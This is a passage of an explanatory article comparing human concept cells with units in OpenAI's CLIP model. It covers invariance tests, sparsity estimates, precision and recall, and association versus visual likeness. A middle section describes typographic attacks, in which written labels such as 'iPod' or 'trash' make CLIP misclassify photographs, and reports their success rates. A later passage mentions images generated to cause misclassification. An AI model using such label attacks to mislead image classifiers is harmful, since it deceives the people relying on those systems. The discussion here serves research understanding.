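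Spider-Man is associated with spiders, but the shared spelling may also help explain why one unit responds to both. Goh and colleagues describe other units whose subjects seem linked mainly by their letters, such as one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, though they don't rule out coincidence.

Writers use "multimodal" in three different ways, which makes the human and CLIP results sound more alike than they are. The word can mean that a unit responds to different styles of picture, such as photographs and drawings. It can mean that the unit also responds to written words, which the person or model still takes in as an image. It can also mean that the unit responds through more than one sense.

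| Unit | Pictures | Written word | Another sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halle Berry neuron | Photographs, a drawing | Yes | None reported |
| Oprah Winfrey neuron | Three pictures | Yes | Spoken name |
| Banana neuron | Picture of a banana | Yes | Smell |
| CLIP unit 244 | Photographs, comics, drawings | Yes | Not possible |

CLIP's image encoder takes only images as input, so its units can respond to photographs, drawings and images of written names, but not to spoken names. Some human neurons respond to spoken names as well.

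### Running the test on a CLIP unit

To run the 2005 test on unit 244, researchers would collect pictures of Spider-Man in several styles, along with a set of other pictures, before looking at any activations. Each picture would need only one showing, and the activations would take the place of the spike counts. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation:

| Picture | Shows Spider-Man? | Activation |
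|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the costume | Yes | 9.0 |
| Comic panel | Yes | 7.5 |
| Written name "Spider-Man" | Yes | 6.0 |
| Photograph of a spider | No | 5.0 |
| Written name "Superman" | No | 2.5 |
| Child's drawing of Spider-Man | Yes | 2.0 |
| Photograph of Batman | No | 1.5 |
| Drawing of a cat | No | 0.5 |
| Street scene | No | −0.5 |
| Photograph of a face | No | −1.0 |

Pairing each of the four Spider-Man pictures with each of the six others gives 24 pairs. The Spider-Man picture gets the stronger response in 22 of them. In the other two, the child's drawing gets a weaker response than the spider and "Superman". The area under the ROC curve is therefore 22/24, or 0.92. Counting the spider as part of the subject would raise it to 24/25, or 0.96.

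As with the photographs of Aniston and Pitt, researchers have to decide which pictures belong together. In the Sydney Opera case, they grouped the pictures by what the patient said the buildings were. The nearest equivalent for CLIP would be to check which caption the model matches to each picture.

Despite an area of 0.92, this unit would probably fail the test. There are 210 ways to choose four pictures from ten, and four of those choices, including the real set, give an area at least this large. The chance that none of the four turns up in 99 random draws is about 15%. A real test would need many more pictures, which is easy to arrange with CLIP.

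With thousands of pictures, even a slight preference for Spider-Man would give a larger area than all 99 surrogates, so the size of the area would matter more than whether the unit passed. It would also help to calculate separate areas for photographs, drawings and words, because a single overall area can hide a unit's failure on one style. Each calculation would compare Spider-Man items with others of the same kind, such as pictures of other costumed heroes or words spelled like "spider".

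The closest published measurement is for the Trump unit. Goh and colleagues searched the internet for photographs of 11 people giving speeches at a microphone and compared the unit's activations across those people. Since everyone was in a similar setting, a podium or microphone can't easily explain the differences. But they tested only photographs in this comparison, and the article reports medians and spreads rather than ROC areas.

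OpenAI also points out that CLIP outperforms earlier vision systems on test sets of sketches, cartoons and other renderings of objects. This is evidence of invariance in the model as a whole, but it doesn't show that any single unit is invariant, because CLIP could recognise a sketch from a combination of units that each respond to only some styles.

### How CLIP reads

CLIP's responses to written words depend partly on spelling. Goh and colleagues compared images of single words to find which produced the most similar activations. For "France", the list included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". A conventional word embedding, computed from text, gave Austria, Belgium and Germany. CLIP also has units for fragments of words, including one for "-ing" that responds more strongly the closer a word's spelling is to its target.

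CLIP links some words by meaning across languages, even though its developers filtered the training data to be English. One unit for positivity responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat". CLIP can also recognise writing as Arabic, Chinese or Japanese, and the unit for the relevant region responds, but Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning.

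A patient who can't read Arabic would presumably show no concept cell response to a name written in Arabic, so a lack of response to Arabic names wouldn't in itself distinguish CLIP from the brain. For both, "responds to the written name" is a claim about particular words in a particular alphabet.

### When the word and the picture disagree

If pictures and words activate the same units, a misleading label might make CLIP misidentify an object. This is called a typographic attack, and Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed trying it after it became clear that the model was using text to classify images. CLIP classified a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times as an iPod, with a probability of 95.5%. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

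To measure how often the attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues added text at eight fixed positions to 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. CLIP classified 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers when the text was "trash", 62.2% as great white sharks when it was "shark", 46.5% as Siamese cats when it was "meow", and 36.4% as piggy banks when it was a row of dollar signs. Each text changed about 7 to 8% of the pixels.

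The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so these success rates are not typical. They also come from a single 2021 model, so they don't show how easily a label can cause errors in the image models in use in 2026.

The attacks provide some evidence about what the units do. The team found the piggy bank, waste container and Siamese cat attacks by looking for units that seemed sensitive to particular text, such as a finance unit that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. These attacks worked, which suggests that the units affect how CLIP classifies a picture. Other attacks, such as "pizza" and "rifle", came from trying the names of ImageNet categories, so their success is weaker evidence about any particular unit.

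Goh and colleagues compare the attacks to the Stroop effect in psychology. When people name the colour of a word's ink, they are slower and make more mistakes if the word names a different colour, such as "green" in red ink. CLIP made errors at a very high rate when the researchers had it classify such pictures by colour.

The likeness is limited, however. People usually get the answer right, and the conflict mainly slows them down, whereas CLIP does the same amount of computation for every picture and can't do more for a hard one. People also know they are supposed to ignore the word, but CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a caption for a picture of the word "green" might well mention green, whatever the colour of the ink.

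A closer comparison would test whether a patient's Halle Berry neuron still fires when the patient sees a photograph of Berry with another actress's name written across it. The experiments of 2005, 2009 and 2020 presented pictures and names separately, so they don't show what a concept cell does when the two conflict.

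## Measuring how selective a unit is

The Jennifer Aniston neuron had a perfect score on the invariance test, but the patient knew thousands of other people, places and things, and the neuron may have responded to some of them. Researchers can only estimate the number by testing a small sample. With CLIP they can test millions of pictures, but they have to decide what counts as a response.

### Rows and columns

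A unit's sparsity is the fraction of pictures to which it responds above a stated threshold. Confusingly, a lower sparsity means a more selective unit. The same responses can also be used to calculate the fraction of units that each picture activates.

The share of pictures that a unit responds to and the share of units that a picture activates have the same average over the whole table, but they can differ widely for a particular unit and picture. Suppose that 100 units each respond to one picture out of 100, so that every unit has a sparsity of 1%. If each unit responds to a different picture, each picture activates 1% of the units. If they all respond to the same picture of Aniston, that picture activates all of them and the other 99 activate none.

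*Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response* (2021), which presents a model of the visual system, cites recordings from macaque visual cortex. In those recordings, the sparseness of the population's response was more closely related to how widely each neuron's firing varied between pictures than to the neurons' selectivity.

Counting ticks ignores the strength of a response. The Treves-Rolls measure, named after two neuroscientists, takes it into account:

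$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j} r_j\right)^2}{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j} r_j^2}$$

Here $S$ is the number of pictures and $r_j$ is the neuron's average firing rate for picture $j$. If a neuron fires at one fixed rate for some pictures and is silent for the rest, $a$ equals the thresholded sparsity. For example, a neuron that fires ten spikes for one picture in 100 and none for the others has a mean of 0.1 and a mean square of 1, so $a$ is 0.01.

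If the neuron also fires a single spike for each of the other 99 pictures, the mean becomes 1.09, the mean square becomes 1.99, and $a$ rises to 0.60. The neuron still responds most strongly to one picture, and any threshold between one and ten spikes still gives a sparsity of 1%.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, make the general point that when strong responses are rare enough, the Treves-Rolls value depends almost entirely on how much the weak ones vary. They mention a published average of 0.34 for neurons in the macaque hippocampus. Some of the large apparent difference between the macaque and human codes may be real, but some probably comes from the formula.

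### From 2.8% to about half a per cent

In the 2005 testing sessions, responsive units responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures (range 0.9 to 22.8%). Quian Quiroga and colleagues found a similar average, 3.1%, in the morning screening sessions.

These averages leave out the 861 units that did not respond to any picture. A unit had to respond to at least one of about 90 pictures to be included, so it could hardly score below 1%. If the unresponsive units count as zero, the 2.8% falls to about 0.4%. The testing sessions also contained several pictures of each subject, so the percentage of pictures a unit responded to isn't the same as the percentage of subjects. The Aniston neuron responded to 8% of the pictures in its session, but the pictures it responded to all showed one person.

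Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated the sparsity of 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients, including units that did not respond. Their method first treats every sparsity from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to values that make the observed responses more probable.

This doesn't help much with a single neuron. If a neuron responds to none of 100 pictures, the average of the resulting estimates is still about 1%, because 100 pictures are too few to distinguish a neuron that responds to one thing in 200 from one that responds to one in 20,000. Waydo and colleagues therefore pooled the neurons recorded in each session. The mean sparsity was 0.54% with the 2005 threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2% with a threshold of three. They concluded that the true value most likely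 lies between 0.2 and 1%.

An adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, by some estimates, so a neuron that responds to 0.54% of them would respond to roughly 50 to 150. The same percentage also describes the share of neurons that respond to a typical picture. If the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, that picture activates about five million.

Waydo and colleagues regard 0.54% as an upper bound because patients saw familiar things, which probably produce more responses than unfamiliar ones, and because most neurons near an electrode stay silent for the whole session and so go uncounted. As many as 140 neurons may lie within range of a four-wire electrode in part of the hippocampus, but researchers typically identify one to five units. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the recorded neurons may have nothing to do with representing objects. Leaving out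 half of the unresponsive units raised it to 0.9%.

The method assumes that all neurons have the same sparsity, but the data give a reason to doubt this. If every neuron had a sparsity of 0.54%, an average session with 42 units and 88 pictures should have 15.9 responsive units. The actual average was 7.9. Yet an average of 16.4 pictures activated at least one unit, close to the predicted 17.9. Both results would make sense if a few units respond much more readily than the rest.

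### Two populations of neurons

Magyar and Collins tested this idea on later recordings of 1,194 hippocampal units, made while patients looked at about 97 pictures. They started with the probability that a neuron with sparsity $\alpha$ responds to exactly $k$ of $S$ pictures, which follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{S}{k}\,\alpha^{k}(1-\alpha)^{S-k}$$

The term $\alpha^{k}$ is the chance of responding to $k$ particular pictures, and $(1-\alpha)^{S-k}$ is the chance of not responding to any of the others. The binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing the $k$ pictures.

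If a fraction $f$ of the neurons has sparsity $\alpha_1$ and the rest have sparsity $\alpha_2$, the formula becomes a weighted average:

$$P(k) = f\binom{S}{k}\alpha_1^{k}(1-\alpha_1)^{S-k} + (1-f)\binom{S}{k}\alpha_2^{k}(1-\alpha_2)^{S-k}$$

Magyar and Collins chose the values that made the observed counts most probable. With a single population, the best sparsity was 0.26%. With two, 7% of the hippocampal units had a sparsity of 2.6%, and the other 93% had a sparsity of 0.1%. (These are the proportions in the abstract. The detailed results give 6% and 94%.) Putting these values into the formulas gives the predictions in the last two columns:

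| Pictures that activated the unit | Units observed | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,014 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 115 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 26 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The single-population model fits badly. It predicts that two or three units would respond to three or more pictures, but 32 did. A higher sparsity would increase the predicted number, but then too few units would respond to none. Magyar and Collins also tried a model in which the second group was completely silent. It fit much better, but it predicted too few units with exactly one response.

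The two-population model fits well in the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, less well in the amygdala, and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex. Many of the units were multi-units, which respond to more pictures than the individual neurons they contain. Two neurons that each respond to 0.1% of pictures would together respond to about 0.2%. When Magyar and Collins assumed that about a third of the units were single neurons and the rest were pairs, the hippocampal estimate changed to 4% of neurons responding to 2.4% of pictures and 96% responding to 0.06%.

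The two groups need not be two types of cell. Magyar and Collins suggest that a neuron that hardly ever responds to celebrities might respond readily to something else, such as tunes, and that a neuron in the busier group might hardly ever respond to other kinds of stimulus. Sparsity therefore describes how a neuron responds to a particular kind of stimulus. The data also can't separate groups with similar sparsities, so 0.1% is an average over neurons that respond very rarely.

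### What 100 pictures can show

The chance that a neuron responds to at least one of 100 pictures is $1-(1-\alpha)^{100}$. For 1,000 hippocampal cells divided as in the model, this gives:

| | Busier group | Near-silent group |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 70 | 930 |
| Sparsity | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one response | 93% | 9.5% |
| Cells that respond at least once | 65 | 89 |
| Cells that respond exactly once | 13 | 84 |

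About 154 of the 1,000 cells (15%) would look responsive, and 58% of those would come from the near-silent group. The total is realistic, since 785 of 4,917 units (16%) responded to at least one of 100 pictures in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019). This match doesn't confirm the model, because a single population with a sparsity of 0.17% would produce the same total. The evidence for two groups comes from how many units respond once, twice or more often.

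The 97 cells that responded to exactly one picture look most like cells for a single concept, and 84 of them belong to the near-silent group. But a cell with a sparsity of 0.1% would still respond to about 10 of every 10,000 things a person knows. In most sessions, none of these things would be among the 100 pictures. When at least one was, there would be a 95% chance that it was the only one, and the cell would then look exactly like a cell for a single person.

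To have a 95% chance of finding another subject that activates this cell, researchers would have to test about 3,000 more. At the 2005 rate of roughly 90 pictures in half an hour, that would take almost 17 hours, and the electrodes can lose a neuron within a few hours. A recording session can therefore show that a cell is very selective, but not that it responds to only one concept.

Magyar and Collins also relate sparsity to the number of concepts in a person's memory:

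$$\text{sparsity} \approx \frac{\text{concepts active at once} \times \text{concepts per cell}}{\text{total number of concepts}}$$

They use "concept" broadly enough to include memories of single events, and suppose that a person has a million. At a sparsity of 0.06%, the number of concepts a picture activates multiplied by the number each cell helps code must equal 600. If a picture activates only one concept, each cell helps code 600. If it activates 20 related concepts, each cell helps code 30. We can't tell from sparsity alone how the 600 divides, but if each cell coded only one concept, a picture would have to activate 600 concepts at once.

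### Activations, tails and negative values

A CLIP unit computes nothing until it gets a picture, so it has no baseline like a neuron's firing before a picture appears. The standard deviations that Goh and colleagues used describe how much a unit's activation varies between pictures, whereas those in the 2005 study describe how much a neuron's firing varies when there is no picture.

This makes it misleading to use the five-standard-deviation rule for both. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of any set of numbers that lies at least $k$ standard deviations above the mean can't exceed $1/(1+k^2)$, which is 3.8% for $k=5$. If a response means an activation at least five standard deviations above the unit's mean, even an unselective CLIP unit will have a sparsity below 4%, but a neuron's sparsity has no such limit.

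The distribution of activations also has a heavy tail. Most activations are near zero, and larger ones become rarer roughly exponentially, much more slowly than in a bell curve. For some pictures, the Trump unit's activation is more than 30 standard deviations above its mean, which would practically never happen in a bell curve. Because there is no clear gap between weak and strong activations, any threshold is partly arbitrary, and moving it can greatly change the sparsity.

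Strongly negative activations might also count as responses. Nick Cammarata found that the images that produce them often have a clear theme. When he labelled images for the Trump unit, the four related to black and gay rights had strongly negative activations. To check this, the team used the top ten image-search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights", without looking at the activations first. Most of the activations were roughly three to six standard deviations below zero, and specific symbols such as rainbow flags had a stronger effect than general ones such as raised fists.

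Since the network then sets negative values to zero, an activation of −6 has the same effect on later layers as one of −0.1. To describe what the unit passes on, measures of selectivity should probably use the values after this step. The Treves-Rolls formula also needs non-negative values. Otherwise, positive and negative activations can cancel out in the mean but not in the mean square, making an unselective unit look extremely selective.

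### Precision and recall in the Trump unit

More than 90% of the images that activated the Trump unit by over 30 standard deviations were related to Donald Trump. This comes from the sample of about 650 images that the team labelled by hand, and it is a measurement of precision, meaning the share of images above a threshold that belong to the category. Recall is the share of the category's images that are above the threshold:

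$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 images in a collection of a million relate to Trump. The unit's activation exceeds 30 standard deviations for 100 images, 92 of which relate to him. At that threshold, its precision is 92%, but its recall is only 9.2%, because the other 908 images related to him fall below the threshold. As with the unit for Africa, labelling a sample of images from each activation level would not reveal these misses.

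A threshold of 30 standard deviations may even rule out high recall. By Cantelli's inequality, at most one image in 901 can be that far above the mean, so if more than one in 901 relates to Trump, some of those images must fall below the threshold.

The team's photographs of people at microphones come closer to measuring recall, because at least half of a person's photographs must score at or above the reported median. But the researchers had removed any photographs that didn't clearly show the face, so these scores don't measure how often the unit misses caricatures, distant shots or the written name.

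### How the verdict changes with the measure

High precision at the top of the range can coexist with very poor recall. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found an example in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They recorded units' activations for 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly, then applied several measures that other researchers had used. One unit seemed to detect monarch butterflies:

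| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 strongest images that show monarchs | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity | $(\mu_A-\mu_B)/(\mu_A+\mu_B)$, where $\mu_A$ is the mean activation for monarchs and $\mu_B$ the mean for other images | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Recall plus the share of other images correctly below the threshold, minus 1, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
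| Recall | Share of monarchs among the 60 strongest images | 0.05 |
| Localist selectivity | Whether every monarch scores higher than every other image | No |

The precision of 0.98 means that 59 of the top 60 images were monarchs. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, and the unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 of them. The difference between means also makes the unit look more selective than it is. The unit was at zero for most of the other images, which keeps their average low even though thousands of them activated it.

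The threshold that maximized informedness gave a better balance, but over 99% of the images above it didn't show monarchs, because only about one image in 580 showed one. Even a threshold that let through every monarch and only a tenth of the other images would produce 58 false alarms for each monarch.

Rarity matters for the human recordings too. Photographs of Aniston made up 8% of the pictures in the session with the Aniston neuron, but she would make up a far smaller share of what a patient sees in daily life. Precision depends on this share, though the area under the ROC curve doesn't, so a neuron that looks precise in a session might produce many more false alarms than hits outside the hospital.

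For other units in AlexNet, the selectivity score depends heavily on the measure. Gale and colleagues analysed 2,239 units in one layer and found that 1,487 scored above 0.9 by the difference between means, but only 14 did by precision. None met the localist standard. In the whole network, the best recall that any unit achieved without a false alarm was 8%. They also examined units that other researchers had called bus detectors in two newer classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, and found them no more selective.

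Jeffrey Bowers, one of the co-authors, had earlier found units that did meet the localist standard in small networks trained to recall lists of words. These units appeared only when the network had to hold several words in memory at once. Bowers and his colleagues argue that dedicated units prevent the patterns for different words from blending together. An image classifier processes one picture at a time, so it may not need them. The memory networks were also much smaller, which could instead explain the difference.

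The Aniston neuron met the localist standard within its session, but her photographs were compared with only 80 other pictures, while the AlexNet units were tested against more than 700,000. A single unusual or mislabelled image is enough for a unit to fail, so the two results don't show that the neuron is more selective. Gale and colleagues did not test CLIP, but the figure for the Trump unit is a precision at the top of its activation range, the same kind of measure that made the butterfly unit look so selective.

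Different measures also give different results for neurons. In *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (2024), 45% of hippocampal units counted as selective because they responded significantly more strongly to one picture than to the others. The study apparently used only about six pictures, and a unit can respond most strongly to one of six while also responding to many other things. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) measured the share of neurons that contributed nothing when a program worked out which of five categories a patient had seen. This share was fairly low, so the study describes the code as distributed. Neither result contradicts a sparsity below 1%, because each study measured something else.

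### Why "under 2% of images" is a different kind of figure

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that each unit has a significant effect on less than 2% of images, a figure that looks very close to the 2.8% from 2005. The paper mainly studies ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP that uses a transformer instead of the convolutional network in RN50x4. The transformer divides the picture into patches and repeatedly combines information from them through a process called attention.

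A unit in this model contributes almost nothing directly to the final image representation, and removing it reveals little about its role because other units compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated the unit's second-order effect, which is what it adds to the representation through later attention layers. This effect depends on the unit's activation at each image patch, how strongly later layers attend to that patch, and a fixed set of weights.

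To see when these effects matter, the researchers replaced them with their averages for all the units in a layer at once and measured how well CLIP still classified ImageNet photographs. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept each unit's real effect only for the small share of images where it was largest. It fell significantly when they replaced the effects on just the 100 images where each unit's effect was largest.

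The 2% therefore measures how much of a unit's output CLIP needs for this task. A unit could be active on many other images without changing how CLIP classifies them, perhaps because later layers give little attention weight to the relevant patches. A unit that recognised a particular politician might contribute little to a test that consists mostly of animals and objects. The 2005 figure, by contrast, counts increases in firing, whatever their effect on the rest of the brain.

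A unit that responds to 2% of images doesn't necessarily respond to only one subject. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so 2% of its images could cover about 20 of them completely.

Gandelsman and colleagues also report the column share for a few sample pictures, where between 29 and 59 units were active, or less than 2% of the layer. But they counted a unit as active only when its effect was above the 98th percentile across ImageNet images. If each unit is active for its top 2% of images, the average image must activate 2% of the units, so the definition largely determines the result.

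### Units with two subjects

Many of these CLIP units are polysemantic. One had its largest effects on pictures of cars and boats, and the descriptions that best matched it included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a yacht. Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to generate pictures intended to make CLIP misclassify them. Across five tests, the average success rate ranged from 5% to 23%, compared with at most about 1% for pictures made from randomly chosen units. The mixed responses therefore seem to affect how CLIP classifies pictures.

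Of the sampled RN50x4 units, 18% were polysemantic, and 8 of the 51 invariant human units (16%) responded to two subjects. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because most of those eight were multi-units. Among single units, only 2 of 30 (7%) responded to two subjects. A unit's two subjects might also have been connected in the patient's mind, in which case the unit wouldn't be polysemantic.

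The human test could also easily miss a second subject that a unit responded to. The testing sessions included an average of 14 people or things, which leaves 13 besides the one that a unit was known to prefer. A neuron with a sparsity of 0.1% would have about a 1% chance of responding to any of those 13, compared with 29% for a neuron with a sparsity of 2.6%. These figures are rough because the team had chosen subjects that activated some unit that morning, but they suggest that many of the 43 units with one known subject would also have responded to others that the patient never saw.

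When a CLIP unit responds to more than one subject, the subjects often seem to be linked. Besides the unit for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, Goh and colleagues mention one for actors and velociraptors. They call these units "conjoined" and suggest that the subjects overlap in one superficial respect, such as spelling, while the unit's other responses diverge. The overlap could be left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet tell the words apart, or it could help CLIP fit more concepts into a limited number of units.

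Researchers can check whether an artificial unit responds to pictures of two subjects because they share a visual feature. For example, a unit in Inception v1 responds to both cat heads and cars. Feature visualization produced a complete cat's head with whiskers, and also the chrome and corners of a car, so the researchers concluded that the unit responds to each separately, not to a shape that eyes and headlights share. In patients, researchers can only show more pictures, and only while the electrodes still pick up the same neuron.

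## Separating identity, association and visual likeness

*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The patient may have linked the two actresses because they appear together. The neuron could also be responding to a broader topic, such as television comedy, or to women with a certain kind of face and hair.

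These explanations make different predictions. A neuron that encodes associations should respond to people the patient associates with each other, even if they look nothing alike. A neuron for a topic should respond to most things that belong to it. A neuron for a certain look should respond to strangers who have that look, but not to written names. The explanations are hard to separate in practice, because co-stars belong to the same topic and are often similar in age and style. Researchers therefore score pairs of pictures for association and for visual likeness, and check which score better predicts whether both pictures activate the same neuron.

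### Scoring the links between people

*Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) analysed 99 sessions with 49 patients, who each saw about 100 pictures of people and places six times. After 24 of the sessions, 12 of the patients rated how closely related they found each pair from a set of 10 to 15 of the pictures, on a scale from 0 to 10.

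For each neuron that responded to more than one picture, the researchers calculated two averages. If $k$ of the $N$ pictures activated the neuron and $a_{ij}$ is the association score for pictures $i$ and $j$, these are:

$$A_{\text{both}} = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{i<j} a_{ij} \qquad A_{\text{one}} = \frac{1}{k(N-k)}\sum_{i}\sum_{m} a_{im}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over the pictures that activated the neuron, and $m$ runs over the others. If the neuron responds to linked things, $A_{\text{both}}$ should be larger.

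One hippocampal neuron responded to three of the patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives. It did not respond to every relative in the session. With ratings rescaled to standard deviations, $A_{\text{both}}$ was 0.89 and $A_{\text{one}}$ was 0.12. Across the 19 single units with more than one response, $A_{\text{both}}$ was significantly larger than $A_{\text{one}}$. The 13 multi-units showed the same tendency, but not significantly. Neurons recorded on the same wire tend to respond to unrelated things, so spike-sorting errors would probably have hidden the effect rather than produced it.

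A hundred pictures make 4,950 pairs, far too many for a patient to rate. For the other sessions, the researchers used a search engine to count how many web pages mentioned both names. The score has this form:

$$a_{ij} = \log_2 \frac{\text{pages naming both}}{\text{pages naming } i \times \text{pages naming } j}$$

Dividing by the separate counts stops very famous people from scoring highly with everyone. Suppose two names each appear on a million pages. If they appear together on 10,000 pages instead of 100, the score rises by $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6.

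With this score, the 129 single units that responded to more than one picture again tended to respond to linked pairs. The gap between the two averages was smaller than with the patients' own ratings, which fits the idea that the neurons reflect each patient's own associations. However, the two results come from different sets of neurons, and the web score left out family members, who probably have some of the strongest personal links to the patients.

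The effect is also small in absolute terms. A neuron that responds to one picture has about a 4% chance of responding to another if the two are closely linked, and about a 1% chance if they are not. Most associates of a person who activates a neuron therefore do not activate it.

A neuron for a broad topic should not be this selective. De Falco and colleagues also tested the topic explanation directly by comparing pairs within one category. When two actors activated the same single unit, they were more closely linked to each other than to other actors in the session. The result was similar for pairs from two different categories, such as an actor and a place. For multi-units, both comparisons fell just short of significance.

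The responses probably didn't occur because a picture of one person made the patient think of the other. They began after 253 milliseconds on average, whereas an earlier study had found an average of 409 milliseconds when patients recalled a picture from a cue. The patients also had no reason to search for connections, since their only task was to indicate whether each picture showed a person. MTL neurons can quickly begin responding to newly paired pictures, but this experiment taught no pairs, so the patients had presumably learned the links in their own lives.

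The control for visual likeness is the weakest. The researchers compared pictures using three pixel measures and found that association distinguished the neurons' preferred pairs better than likeness did. Pixel measures can detect that two faces are more alike than a face and a landscape, but they are poor at detecting that two people look alike. Differences in lighting, pose and background can change the pixels more than a different person does. The 2016 results therefore leave open whether some of these neurons respond to a type of face.

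### An aeroplane, a cabin and Leslie Nielsen

Six showings are too few to tell whether a neuron responds equally to two linked pictures. In *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018) therefore followed each screening session with a second one, in which six patients saw about 14 pictures 25 to 35 times each. Of the 81 units that responded, 37 responded to more than one picture.

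One of these units, in the hippocampus, responded about equally to pictures of a Boeing aeroplane, the inside of an aeroplane and the actor Leslie Nielsen, who had a major role in the film *Airplane!* Visual likeness can't explain this, since Nielsen looks nothing like an aeroplane.

The 37 units yielded 208 pairs of pictures that activated the same unit. The strength of the response differed significantly in only 14% of the pairs, and its timing in 19%. But seven units that each responded to five or more pictures account for 138 of the 208 pairs, so the percentages mostly describe those seven.

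Counting units avoids this problem. The researchers trained a program to use a unit's spike count to identify which of its preferred pictures the patient was seeing. The program beat chance for eight of the 37 units, and for six of those eight, the preferred pictures were not closely linked. Units that responded to linked things therefore rarely distinguished between them.

A 2020 study by Rey and colleagues, which compared pictures and names of the same person, makes this result more striking. Response strength differed in 20% of pairs of pictures of one person and 14% of pairs of different people or things, which is not a significant difference. Timing differed less often for pictures of one person, in under 10% of pairs. So when such a neuron fires, its spike count gives little indication of whether the patient is seeing the same person again or an associate.

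Another example is the neuron that responded to photographs of Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three acted in *Rocky* films, so Arruda and Quian Quiroga conclude that the neuron reflected an association from the patient's experience rather than the category of *Rocky* characters.

This rules out a neuron for the whole cast, but not one for a narrower topic. Stallone played Rocky, while Mr. T and Lundgren played his opponents in *Rocky III* and *Rocky IV*, so a neuron for the villains of the series would respond in the same way. A shared look is a less likely explanation, because the two men don't look much alike and the neuron also responded to a written name.

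### A map of faces

*Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed evidence for the rival explanation. The paper defines a feature neuron as one that responds to faces that look alike, whoever the people are. Its co-authors include Emanuela De Falco and Hernan Rey, who were lead authors on the two association studies.

Twelve patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and pressed a button whenever a photograph repeated. The researchers analysed 1,577 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus. They counted a neuron as responding to particular people if its firing varied significantly between celebrities and its average firing for at least one celebrity was two standard deviations above the mean for all 50. Of the 155 neurons that met both criteria, 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to several, usually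 two or three.

To measure likeness, the researchers ran the photographs through VGG-16, a neural network trained to recognise faces. Its layers represent each photograph as thousands of numbers. A program called t-SNE then placed photographs with similar numbers close together on a flat map. The network had information only about faces, not about careers or marriages, and the researchers used no recordings from the patients to make the map.

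They then marked each photograph on the map with a neuron's firing rate and smoothed the result. To find regions where the neuron fired more than expected, they compared this map with 1,000 versions in which they shuffled the responses among the photographs. For 42 of the 102 neurons (41%), all the preferred celebrities were in a single region. People within a region tended to share a combination of features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness.

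Five patients later rated all 1,225 pairs of celebrities, once for how conceptually related they were and once for how alike they looked. The two ratings correlated at 0.40 on average, so a neuron whose responses track one will often appear to track the other. To separate visual likeness from conceptual relatedness, the researchers tested the 62 multiple-identity neurons from these patients in two ways. For each neuron, they compared pairs of preferred celebrities with pairs that included only one preferred celebrity, first by distance in the face network and then by the patient's rating of how related the two were.

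| | Conceptual association | No conceptual association |
|---|---|---|
| **Visual likeness** | 21 | 16 |
| **No visual likeness** | 6 | 19 |

Of the 62 neurons, 37 fit likeness and 27 fit association. Six fit association alone, compared with 16 for likeness alone. For the 21 that fit both, it is unclear which matters, because the preferred celebrities looked alike and the patient also seemed to see them as related.

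The labels for individual neurons are less certain than they appear in the table. If a neuron responds to two of the 50 celebrities, it has one preferred pair, which the test compares with the 96 pairs that contain only one of those two celebrities. The preferred pair could easily be unusual by chance. The totals are more informative than any one label, but 62 neurons from five patients is a small sample.

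Cao and colleagues also used the web score, but their results conflict with the 2016 study. Celebrities who activated the same neuron were no more closely linked on the web than other pairs, even for neurons whose preferred faces did not cluster. This may be because all the patients saw the same 50 celebrities, whereas De Falco and colleagues had chosen some pictures to suit each patient's interests. The web score was also a poor guide to what people thought, correlating at only 0.16 with volunteers' average ratings, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence against association.

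### One showing per photograph

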